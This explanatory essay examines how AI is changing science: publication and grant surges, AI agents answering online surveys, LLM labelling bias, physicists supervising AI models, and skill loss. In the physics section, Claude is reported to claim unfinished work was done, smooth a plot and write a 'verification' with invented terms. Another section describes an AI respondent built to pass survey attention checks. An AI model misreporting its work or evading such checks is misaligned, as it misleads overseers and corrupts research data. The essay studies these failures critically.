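Suppose "underscore" appears in 1% of human abstracts, 11% of AI ones and 3% of current ones (the numbers are invented). Then α is (3 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 20%. A single word could become more common for other reasons, so the method compares many words at once. Kusumegi and colleagues treated a scientist as an adopter from the first abstract whose α passed a threshold.

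Counting telltale words works better for a large pool of texts than for one abstract, which has few words to count. It misses authors who heavily edit the chatbot's text, and it can't identify which co-author used the chatbot. The telltale words also change. Bekkerman and colleagues found 796 words that surged after 2022 and 71 that rose and then dropped. "Delve" was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, as newer models used it less and people learned to delete it. Anyone still using "delve" to measure AI use would have wrongly concluded that scientists were giving up AI.

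### Output after adoption

Scientists who adopted AI posted 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN than similar scientists who had not. These figures are hard to interpret because the adoption date is the date of a paper in which a detector found AI use. A scientist who is just finishing three projects is more likely to be flagged, and also looks more productive from the same month. Kusumegi and colleagues mention this problem and do not claim that AI caused the increase, though it persisted through many changes to their method.

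The increase also appears in peer-reviewed articles, so it isn't limited to preprints, which anyone can post even if no journal would accept them. In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) counted only peer-reviewed articles in economics, psychology and other social sciences. They matched authors whose writing showed signs of AI use with similar authors whose writing did not, 107,418 people in all. The AI group published 19% more than the comparison group in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Under other definitions of the AI group, the 2025 figure ranged from 52% to 88%.

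The average rank of the journals rose by about 1%. Authors who save time on writing can finish more papers or improve the ones they have, and these authors seem to have used the time mostly to finish more papers. But the extra papers were evidently good enough for journals of about the usual rank, unless AI also made it harder for those journals to recognise a weak paper.

### Writing in a second language

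Scientists with Asian names who worked at institutions in Asia had some of the largest gains in Kusumegi and colleagues' study: 43.0% on arXiv, 89.3% on bioRxiv and 88.9% on SSRN. For those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, gains ranged from 23.7% to 46.2%. Names only roughly indicate a person's first language, but Filimonovic and colleagues found the same pattern when comparing countries, and also found larger gains for early-career researchers.

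A randomised experiment also points this way. For *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected 31,020 arXiv preprints and emailed AI-written feedback on half of them to their authors. Within a month, that half had 12.55% more revisions than the other. The increase was 19.9% among papers from places where English is not dominant, but there was no clear effect in English-speaking places. The absolute effect was tiny, about one extra revision for every 200 papers, and a revised paper isn't necessarily better. Still, the feedback was assigned at random, so the difference can't be due to productive people choosing to use AI.

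A researcher who used to spend a month turning good results into acceptable English can now spend that month on research. This benefits science as well as the researcher, because some good work used to be lost simply for being badly written.

AI may also help people find more of the literature. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and that they cited slightly newer and less famous work than before. This is compatible with the narrower spread of subjects in Hao and colleagues' study, since a person can read widely and still choose a popular problem.

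### When good prose stops being a signal

Editors have long used a paper's writing as a rough guide to the care behind it. Kusumegi and colleagues tested this with a readability formula that rates text as more complex when its sentences are longer and its words have more syllables. Among preprints without signs of AI, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to appear later in a journal or conference. The relation reversed in AI-assisted preprints, where more complex writing went with a lower chance of publication. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference showed the same reversal.

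Complex prose may not have made these papers worse. Among AI-assisted papers, complexity may partly reflect how much the chatbot wrote and how little the author edited, and authors who don't edit a chatbot's text may take as little care with the analysis. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a good preprint from spring 2024 had little time to get published before the data ended in June.

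Polished writing now takes almost no effort, so an editor with too many submissions still can't learn much about the work from it. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will judge papers by the authors' names and universities instead. That would hurt the researchers whom AI writing helped most.

### Ten researchers and a fixed reward

Economists distinguish the private return to an activity, which goes to the person doing it, from the social return, which includes everyone else. Take ten researchers who each write two papers a year, or three with AI. A fixed pot of jobs and grants is shared out by number of papers (all the numbers in this example are invented). One of the researchers faces these possibilities:

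| Who uses AI | This researcher's papers | Everyone's papers | This researcher's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Only this researcher | 3 | 21 | 14.3% |
| Only the other nine | 2 | 29 | 6.9% |
| Everybody | 3 | 30 | 10% |

A researcher competing with nine others gets a larger share by using AI, whatever the others do. Once all ten use it, each is back to a 10% share, and there are ten more papers to review.

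Whether science gains or loses depends on what the papers are worth. Say that each of the original 20 is worth 10 points to science and costs colleagues 1 point to review, which makes a net value of 180. If the 30 papers are worth v points each on average, the new total is 30v − 30, and the group loses when

30v − 30 < 180, or v < 7

So everyone is better off if the papers are as good and as varied as before, but if haste and overlap cut the value of the average paper by more than 30%, the group loses, which is an incentive failure. The researchers' incentives are the same in both cases, so everyone adopting AI doesn't show that it helps the field.

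Nobody has measured v. Journal ranks in the social sciences have held steady, which suggests the average paper there hasn't become 30% worse, but a journal's rank doesn't show how much a paper overlaps with others. The 4.63% smaller spread of topics doesn't measure a loss of value either.

### Forty applications in one round

Grants fit the model even better, because the money available in any one year is fixed, however many applications are submitted. In a July 2025 notice, NIH (2025), the main US funder of medical research, reported evidence that AI had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It now accepts at most six a year from each investigator. It also does not consider an application to be the applicant's own idea if AI "substantially developed" any section, and it can stop the funding if it discovers this after the award.

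NIH acknowledges that few people sent more than six applications, so the limit, like arXiv's monthly cap, does little to reduce the total number. If ten of 1,000 investigators send 20 applications each and the rest send one, the total is 1,190. The limit reduces this to 1,050. If the other 990 then each use AI to write a second application, the total rises to 2,040, with everyone still within the limit.

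Other funders have seen broad growth of this kind. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports the results of Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon's survey of 12 funders in six countries. Applications rose by 17% from 2022 to 2024 and by 57% from 2022 to 2025, so they grew by about a third in the last year. EU-Büro's *ERC Synergy Grant Call 2026* reports that the European Research Council received 957 applications, 34% more than the year before, for about 50 Synergy Grants, which fund small teams of leading scientists.

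AI is probably only part of the cause. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to Britain's main public funder rose by over 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved. The success rate must have fallen by about 72%, compared with 44% if only the number of applications had changed. The seven years began well before ChatGPT, and as grants become scarcer, researchers have to apply more often to win one. Wellcome's *rethinking future research funding* also mentions financial pressure on universities.

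AI-assisted proposals also resemble earlier ones more closely. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied confidential applications from two large American universities and all public awards by NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They ranked each abstract by how much it differed from what the same agency had funded the year before. Awards with heavy signs of AI ranked 4 to 5 percentile points lower than those with light signs, even when the same investigator had written both. Having a chatbot rewrite old abstracts hardly changed the abstracts' average distinctiveness, so the similarity seems to lie in the ideas as well as the wording. But investigators may also reserve AI for their safer proposals, in which case AI isn't causing the similarity.

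At NIH, heavy AI use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher and about 5% more papers afterwards, but no clear increase in highly cited papers. At NSF, it had no detectable association with funding or output. The NIH result is what the model would predict if reviewers reward familiar ideas. In that case, applicants benefit, but the agency funds a less varied set of projects.

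Rees and Wilsdon think a ban on AI in applications would be impossible to enforce. They would rather have funders use AI themselves, for example to shortlist applicants whose track records fit what they promise. They warn that this could steer even more money to people who have already succeeded, and newcomers have little record to check. UKRI is opening up the data behind up to 2,000 proposals to test whether AI can reduce reviewers' workload. It could use the same data to count the first-time applicants whom the human panel funded but an AI shortlist would have dropped.

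## AI answers in surveys and labelled data

Reviewers of papers and grant applications usually take the data as given. In the social sciences, much of the data consists of answers to online surveys or labels for texts, such as "hostile" or "left-wing". AI can now produce both, so the data can contain errors before anyone runs a test, and even an honest analysis will carry them into the result.

### An AI that takes surveys

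Platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk pay people small sums to answer surveys online. Researchers add attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, to catch people who click without reading. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that answers as an invented person and remembers its earlier answers. Westwood gave it 20 attention checks, 300 times each, and it passed all but 10 of the 6,000 trials (99.8%). The checks test whether a respondent is paying attention, so passing them doesn't show that the respondent is human.

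Westwood then analysed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had about 1,600 respondents on average. Adding 10 to 52 AI respondents instructed to favour one candidate would have changed who was ahead. Adding 55 to 97 would have moved the new result outside the margin of error.

The lower numbers are small mainly because the race was close. If one candidate leads by 784 to 768 in a poll of 1,600, then 17 fake answers put the other ahead. But that lead is already within the margin of error, which is about 2.5 points for each candidate's share. The range of 55 to 97 is more worrying, since it is only 3 to 6% of a sample. An attacker would still have to create the accounts and have the pollster select them, as Westwood concedes. Polls that contact people through random phone numbers or addresses are probably immune.

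AI answers put experiments at risk even without an attacker. In a copy of a well-known study of support for military strikes, the AI correctly guessed the purpose in 85% to 96% of runs, depending on the version. A respondent who knows what the researcher hopes to find may give answers that support it. People also have a financial incentive to use AI to answer surveys. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* puts the cost of an AI response at about five cents, while a survey typically pays $1.50.

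### How common AI answers are

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping a panel account for months while the company looks for odd patterns. It also criticises Westwood for withholding the code, although publishing it would have helped fraudsters too. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

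*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest count of AI agents among survey respondents, covering 5,200 people from ten platforms. The team's detector flagged 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk as coming from AI agents, and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged MTurk responses probably came from scripted bots instead, because their answers were poor, while real AI agents did better than people on nearly every measure of quality.

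Prolific funded a study of its own detector for AI-completed surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector correctly classified all 125 AI-completed surveys and all 124 human ones in a test. Westwood declined to collaborate, citing Prolific's financial stake, and pointed out that outside researchers cannot try the detector. So no independent researcher knows how well it would detect an agent built to fool it.

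*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of the failures may have come from people who asked a chatbot for help or paid less attention at home than they would have in a lab. Indirect signs of AI can mislead. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, a team that had suspected bots in its Prolific data now accepts that its statistical markers did not establish this. Agents are probably still rare on the better panels, but the best evidence for this comes from a company that sells a panel.

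Chat histories provide firmer evidence about people who use chatbots. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their 712,930 Prolific submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. About 68% of these people had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they had used it for only 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over the three years. 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, since three quarters of the group also regularly used other AI services, or lower, since the group included only frequent ChatGPT users.

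An average of 1% would do little harm to most studies. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI help with 10% of responses would shrink an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. The number of participants a study needs grows with the square of that ratio:

(0.40 / 0.36)² ≈ 1.23

The researcher would need about 23% more people, which is expensive, but online research would still be feasible. However, AI use is far more common in some tasks than others, and published estimates for single studies go as high as 35%.

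People who use AI against the rules also face little risk of losing payment. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, about the same rate as for other submissions. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions with a payment decision where the instructions had clearly banned AI. Researchers had approved and paid for all of them. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers screens only open-ended questions, but about half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple choice or other fixed answers.

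### What panel companies have done

Prolific checks identity documents and has offered a separate check for bots since February 2026. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter from Prolific's chief executive, promises researchers twice the cost of any response in which an AI agent is detected. This gives the company a reason to keep agents out, but researchers receive nothing for agents that go undetected. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) lists phone verification, matching against public records and a cap on how many surveys one person can take as safeguards. CloudResearch's *The AI Bot Threat to Survey Research* reported that the company was not yet seeing such agents.

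Bradley also argues that cheap panels end up costing more per good respondent. At a strict quality threshold, a good respondent costs $8.26 from panels that recruit their own members and $74.43 from marketplaces that resell access to other panels. Prolific recruits its own panel members, so the figures favor it and need an independent check.

Researchers can also do their own screening. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting broadly for a short first study and inviting only the good respondents to the main one. This should work well against careless people, but it could backfire against AI agents, which give better answers than most humans and would easily pass the first round. The method therefore needs identity checks as well. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing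 bogus respondents generally improves the data but that no single method does so reliably.

### A false difference from a 90% accurate model

Texts written by real people still have to be labelled before a computer can count them. Student assistants used to do most of this work, but a language model can now label thousands of texts very cheaply. Researchers usually test the model by comparing some of its labels with human ones. Pew Research Center, for example, refined a prompt for sorting open-ended survey answers until the model agreed with human coders 89% of the time.

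Suppose a team wants to know whether teenagers' posts are more hostile than adults' posts. In truth, 20% are hostile in both groups, but the model often mistakes teenage slang for abuse (all the numbers are invented):

| | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly hostile | 200 | 200 |
| Hostile posts the model misses | 25 | 20 |
| Harmless posts it labels hostile | 25 | 130 |
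| Total labelled hostile | 200 | 310 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 85% |

The model is 90% accurate overall, but it labels 31% of the teenagers' posts as hostile and 20% of the adults'. This 11-point difference is false, even though its p-value is about 0.00000002. Labelling more posts would not help, because it would lower the p-value further without shrinking the difference.

Labelling errors bias an estimate less when they are spread evenly than when they are concentrated in one group. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a drug with a true effect of 1.0 on the risk of a side effect. A labeller that was 85% accurate and erred at random gave an estimate of 0.62, while one that was 93.6% accurate but missed side effects mostly in treated patients gave 0.37, making the drug look much safer than it was.

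### How often the conclusions are wrong

The largest test on real data is by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science, such as judging whether a party manifesto leans left or right. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the human labels and the models' labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

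The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, averaged across two types of error. When labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced human labels, 26% of the comparisons that had shown no significant difference now showed one, and 36% of the real differences disappeared or changed direction. The smallest models led to a wrong conclusion about half the time, hardly better than random labelling. Error rates across tasks ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some judgements of ideology.

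This way of counting is rather strict. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's give 0.06, that counts as a wrong conclusion even though the two estimates may be almost the same. Error rates peaked near the 0.05 threshold but stayed high well away from it. The models are from the GPT-4o generation. Today's probably do better, since larger models made fewer errors in the study, but the gains from extra size were already shrinking.

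A researcher who wants a particular result can nearly always get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Choosing a combination for its result is selective reporting at the labelling stage, but someone who tries five prompts and keeps the one that gives the desired result may not think of it as cheating. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

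Honest researchers can also get different answers by picking different models. Yang and Wang had eight models re-mark the pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. All eight sets of marks showed a benefit, but its size ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human markers. In a study of how Russian state television assigns credit and blame for economic news, some models produced results that matched the original finding and others produced results in the opposite direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that switching models partway through a project could therefore reverse the project's conclusion.

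AI labelling can also work very well. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) used it to study a grammatical change in English. In one check, the team looked at where the model's errors fell as well as how many there were. The 12 errors were scattered over eight decades and five kinds of text, and correcting them all would have left the pattern unchanged.

### Checking a random sample by hand

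A researcher can remove the bias without labelling everything by hand. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose having experts label a random sample of the texts and using the model's errors there to correct the full result. In the simplest case, for each group:

corrected share = model's share in all texts − (model's share in the sample − experts' share in the sample)

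Say experts read 200 of the 1,000 teenage posts and find 44 hostile ones (22%), while the model labelled 66 of the same posts hostile (33%). The model's share is 11 points too high, so its figure of 31% for all 1,000 posts is corrected to 31 − 11 = 20%. The experts' labels alone would have given 22%, because the sample happened to contain a few more hostile posts than usual, which the AI labels help to correct for.

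The price is a less precise answer. If experts read 200 posts from each group, the estimated difference between teenagers and adults would on average come out like this:

| Method | Posts read by hand | Estimated difference | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 0 | 11 points | ±3.8 |
| Hand labels only | 400 | 0 points | ±7.8 |
| AI labels with correction | 400 | 0 points | ±6.4 |
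| Everything by hand | 2,000 | 0 points | ±3.5 |

At two minutes a post, the correction takes about 13 hours of reading, compared with 67 hours for labelling every post by hand. The corrected estimate is as precise as one based on about 600 hand labels, so the AI labels save the team from reading only about 200 more posts. A more accurate model would save more reading.

The full method of Egami and colleagues also works for regressions, and it stays valid however biased the model is. But researchers who use it must control each text's chance of being checked, so they can't just check the ones that look interesting. In one of Egami and colleagues' simulations with 90% accurate labels, 95% confidence intervals computed without a correction contained the true value only 40% of the time.

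*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 expert labels because corrections for errors in AI labels became unstable with fewer. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections greatly reduced false positives but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points, compared with mixing human and AI labels without a correction. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no AI labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions, though about 20% were still wrong. A team that can label 1,000 texts by hand may therefore not benefit from adding AI labels.

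Experts also disagree with one another. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend the method so that two people label each sampled text and an expert settles a random share of the cases. In their simulations, people check 10% of 50,000 texts, which Chew and Williams call a modest budget. At two minutes per text, the two readers would need over 330 hours in total. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes combining several imperfect measurements instead of using expert labels. This would save a lot of reading, but several models may well misread teenage slang in the same way.

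### Openly simulated respondents

Some researchers ask a language model to answer survey questions as a particular person, such as a 60-year-old farmer from Iowa, and disclose this to readers. This differs from an undisclosed AI answer in a human survey because readers can discount the results, and the researcher can rerun the simulation or compare its answers with those of real people.

Simulating respondents with AI is useful mainly before the real survey. A team can try 50 wordings of a question in an afternoon, find the ambiguous ones, and test its analysis code on realistic answers. No one has to answer badly drafted questions, which matters more when the questions are about abuse or suicide. If the simulation is wrong, the team has lost an afternoon and can still correct the error with the human survey.

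Simulated respondents are a poor replacement for a survey. Smith (2026) found in a Pew study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Researchers studying political division could easily mistake these exaggerations for real results.

Researchers can also use the correction for AI labels to include simulated answers in the final estimate. A pollster could have a model predict the answer of everyone on a voter list, interview a few hundred of them chosen at random, and use the model's errors in that sample to correct the total. If the predictions are poor, the result is little better than an estimate from the interviews alone.

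The comparison only works if the people interviewed answer for themselves. *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a study of how people and AI could work together in survey research, recruited 1,201 people on Prolific. The researchers had to screen the written answers for bots and ask participants whether they had used AI.

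## Scientists supervising AI, and the skill this takes

Experts can correct an AI's labels because they can label the texts themselves. Checking an AI's work in theoretical physics requires being able to do the calculation, which far fewer people can do. In late 2025, two experienced physicists each produced a paper with AI and described how they did it. One found that a central formula was wrong before the paper came out. The other's paper passed peer review, but other physicists then disputed that it supported its conclusions.

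### Schwartz and Claude

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard professor who wrote a textbook on quantum field theory, wanted to know whether he could get Claude Opus 4.5 to do a real calculation using only text prompts. Under the rules described in *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), his account published by Anthropic, he could not edit any files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in the work of other AI models.

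When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles. A number called the C-parameter describes its shape, from 0 for two back-to-back jets to 1 for particles flying evenly in all directions. For three particles,

C = 6(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) / (x₁x₂x₃)

where the x's are the particles' shares of the energy, scaled so that they add up to 2. The largest possible value comes from three equal shares of 2/3, which give C = 3/4. The simplest approximation therefore predicts nothing above 3/4, and the next one, with four particles, gives infinite values just above it. The task was to repair the prediction there.

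Schwartz chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, which he was confident he could solve himself. The resulting paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), explains that he had already helped develop the method for two similar quantities. The leading models all failed when he gave them the whole job in one prompt. He then had three models draw up a plan of 102 smaller tasks, and after three days Claude had a 20-page draft with equations and plots. The draft looked professional at first, but no longer did once he read it.

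| What Claude did | What it took to notice |
|---|---|
| Declared the first stage finished after 7 of its 14 tasks | Comparing the work with the plan |
| Left one of three kinds of uncertainty out of a plot, then smoothed the curve | Knowing what such a plot must include |
| Copied the central formula from a different physical system | Hours of expert work; Schwartz missed it at first |
| Wrote a "verification" containing terms that were not in the paper | Comparing it with the paper |
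| Missed terms in a calculation, as did the GPT and Gemini models that checked it | Going through the calculation in detail |

Anyone patient could have caught the skipped tasks and invented terms, but it took a specialist to spot the wrong formula, which every later result depended on. Schwartz then needed only two sentences to tell Claude what to derive again. Claude also didn't know which tests physicists normally use to check this kind of result. When Schwartz named one, Claude ran it in about five minutes, while a student who had to learn the test first might have taken two weeks.

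Claude was unreliable at checking its own work because it tended to stop after finding one error. The other two models helped, and GPT solved one integral that Claude had got wrong, but agreement among all three did not prove that a result was correct.

Schwartz spent about 50 to 60 hours supervising 270 sessions and 110 drafts. The work involved 51,248 messages, or around 15 for every minute of supervision, so he can't have read most of them and had to know what to check.

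He estimates that the project would have taken three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. It took two weeks, roughly six to eleven times as fast as working alone. This is one physicist's guess about his own work, published on the website of the company that sells the model. But the account describes many of the model's failures, which makes the rest easier to believe.

### Hsu and GPT-5

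Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University took on the more open question of whether the law that governs how a quantum system changes could depend on the system's current state and still be compatible with relativity. Physicists call such a law nonlinear. The law in ordinary quantum mechanics is linear, which means it does not depend on the state.

*Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) examines whether quantum mechanics can be nonlinear without conflicting with relativity. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu says that the main idea came from GPT-5, after he had asked it about a paper on the subject that he co-wrote in 2014. Relativity has no single correct "now", so physicists can slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and their predictions must not depend on the slicing. For example, moving a slice forward a little at one point and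 then at a distant point must give the same result as making the two moves in the opposite order. Hsu turns this requirement into an equation and argues that nonlinear theories violate it. Some copies of the AI models he used generated steps and others checked them, and *Physics Letters B* accepted the paper after peer review.

Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the equation tests for something else. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, compared what it does to linear and nonlinear theories. In a local theory, the law at each point depends only on conditions at that point:

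| | Local | Nonlocal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | passes | fails |
| Nonlinear | passes | fails |

The result depends only on the column. A test can reject a linear theory and accept a nonlinear one without testing for nonlinearity.

The local nonlinear theory ought to fail, because Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed some 35 years ago that such theories conflict with relativity. Suppose Alice and Bob share two entangled particles whose spins always turn out opposite. Before anyone measures, the average value of Bob's spin is 0. If Alice finds her particle "up", the average for Bob's becomes −1 at once, however far away he is. In a nonlinear theory, the law governing Bob's particle can depend on that average, so Alice's measurement instantly changes the law. The slicing test leaves out measurements on entangled particles, so it cannot detect this conflict with relativity.

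In Hsu's paper, the local theory passes only if operations at distant points can be done in either order, and Hsu argues that nonlinear evolution destroys this property. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, finds that this argument shows only that the property might fail. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on “Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics”*, argues that the property survives and that the paper's central claim is therefore incorrect. Diósi holds that the local theory remains consistent with relativity's equations even though it breaks causality, while Oppenheim, another critic, counts the instant influence as a violation of relativity.

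Hsu replied in the comments under Oppenheim's blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). He pointed to a 2021 model by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, which was designed to avoid faster-than-light signals but fails the new test. He suggested that the test may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. But Oppenheim classes this model as nonlocal, so his objection already implies that it would fail. Nirmalya Kajuri still considers the model's failure potentially the paper's most important result, because he knew of no published proof that the model had a problem with causality.

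Kajuri also pointed to a 1999 paper by Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan, which GPT-5 had not mentioned. It suggests that the slicing method itself breaks down in more than two dimensions. Hsu answered that this result concerns large changes of slice, while his test uses tiny ones. Varadarajan disagreed when Kajuri asked him, and Hsu then suggested that a coarser version of the theory might avoid the problem. Hsu's paper may contain a useful test for one class of theories, but it does not support its general claim about nonlinear theories.

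### What the supervisors could check

Both supervisors were experts, and Hsu had published on this question. Schwartz could compare Claude's work with standard tests and with a simulation. Hsu's models checked the algebra, but the disputed step was the interpretation of that algebra. This verification failure is much like the one where valid Lean code proves a different theorem from the paper's. Testing the equation on a linear, nonlocal theory would have exposed the problem.

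Even Oppenheim needed more than one reading to find the error. The first version of his post called the paper unnecessary but said he had no reason to think it was wrong. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed the error when he asked them to review the paper, and recognised it only after he pointed it out.

The two papers also describe their use of AI very differently. Schwartz's abstract says Claude did all the calculations and prepared the manuscript. Hsu's acknowledgements mention AI models used "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", but his companion article says that GPT-5 supplied the main idea and that the models helped generate the finished paper. Oppenheim praises Hsu's openness, and the companion article deserves credit, but someone who read only the journal paper would not have known which part to check most closely.

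Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, fears a flood of papers whose errors only experts can find, and too few experts to find them. In the comments under his post *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Sabine Hossenfelder replies that physicists have published hundreds of papers with the same sort of confusion, and that GPT's work is no worse than the average in the field. Even if she is right about the average, the number of papers could still rise a great deal, while the experts needed to read them take decades to train.

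Newer models have done harder work, and experts have still helped check it. An unreleased OpenAI model ran for 12 hours on a physics problem and produced a proof, which four physicists then spent a week checking by hand and writing up (Harvard Gazette, 2026). Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra led a proof in particle theory, following a strategy from Nathaniel Craig, a theorist visiting OpenAI for a year. *AI and Chiral Fermions* quotes Craig as saying that the proof took several rounds of work with the model and outside experts.

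### Learning with the answer available

Schwartz says the routine work he gave Claude is one of the main ways graduate students learn. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), a study of PhD researchers, also describes doctoral research tasks as both producing results and training the person who does them. When an AI does a task, the supervisor still gets the result, but no student learns from doing it.

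In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using an AI assistant affects learning. Their 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant during the tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where the researchers work. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes instead of 25, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a supervisor of AI code needs most. The Decoder reports that the group without AI ran into more errors during the task, which apparently helped them understand the library.

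Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40% (InfoQ, 2026). But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked conceptual questions may already have been stronger programmers. The trial was also small, and its reported effect size is compatible with a true gap of about 4 to 30 points. Because the trial was short, it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio.

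Larger trials have found similar losses. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises one in which roughly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the exam, which everyone took without it. A version with safeguards for learning largely removed the harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 adults solved fraction problems in a study lasting about 13 minutes. Some had an AI assistant, which was removed without warning before the last three problems. They did worse on those three problems and were less persistent than the adults who had worked without it throughout.

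AI can also improve learning, though a general chatbot that hands over the solution often harms it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a supervised trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, mainly among people who had used the assistant for explanations. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students whose teachers designed AI tools for their own courses. Students learned more, as measured by supervised in-person exams.

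Nobody seems to have run such a trial with doctoral students. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews randomised trials whose participants include medical and dental students, undergraduates and schoolchildren. Zaccagnino and colleagues cite a study which found that US science and engineering graduates were less likely to go into academic research if their dissertations showed signs of AI writing. This may only mean that people who planned to leave academia put less effort into the writing. A proper trial would have to last years, because learning to judge research results takes far longer than learning a programming library, and the AI would change several times before the trial ended.

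### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in a 1983 article, *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate the routine part of a job and leave an operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. The remaining failures are rare and often serious, so the operator gets the hardest part of the job. But people keep a skill by using it, and the machine now does the work the operator used to practise on.

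Suppose a scientist checks 1,000 AI results a year, of which one in ten is wrong, and catches 90% of the errors (all the numbers are invented). Ten errors get through. Now the AI improves until only one result in 1,000 is wrong. The scientist sees about one error a year, gets out of practice and catches only 30%:

| | Errors a year | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI, practised scientist | 100 | 90% | 10 |
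| Better AI, unpractised scientist | 1 | 30% | 0.7 |
| Better AI on unfamiliar work, unpractised scientist | 100 | 30% | 70 |

Losing the skill to supervise AI does little harm as long as the AI stays reliable. But research often moves to problems unlike those on which the AI did well, and the old error rate can then return. If nobody in the lab can recognise or correct the errors, this is a control failure, even with a person formally in charge.

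da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, apply Bainbridge's argument to laboratories in which robots run the experiments and AI picks the next one. Experienced chemists know from years at the bench how an instrument behaves when something is wrong, or how a pipette feels. Young chemists who start in an automated lab may never learn this, and their seniors may gradually forget it. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure any such loss.

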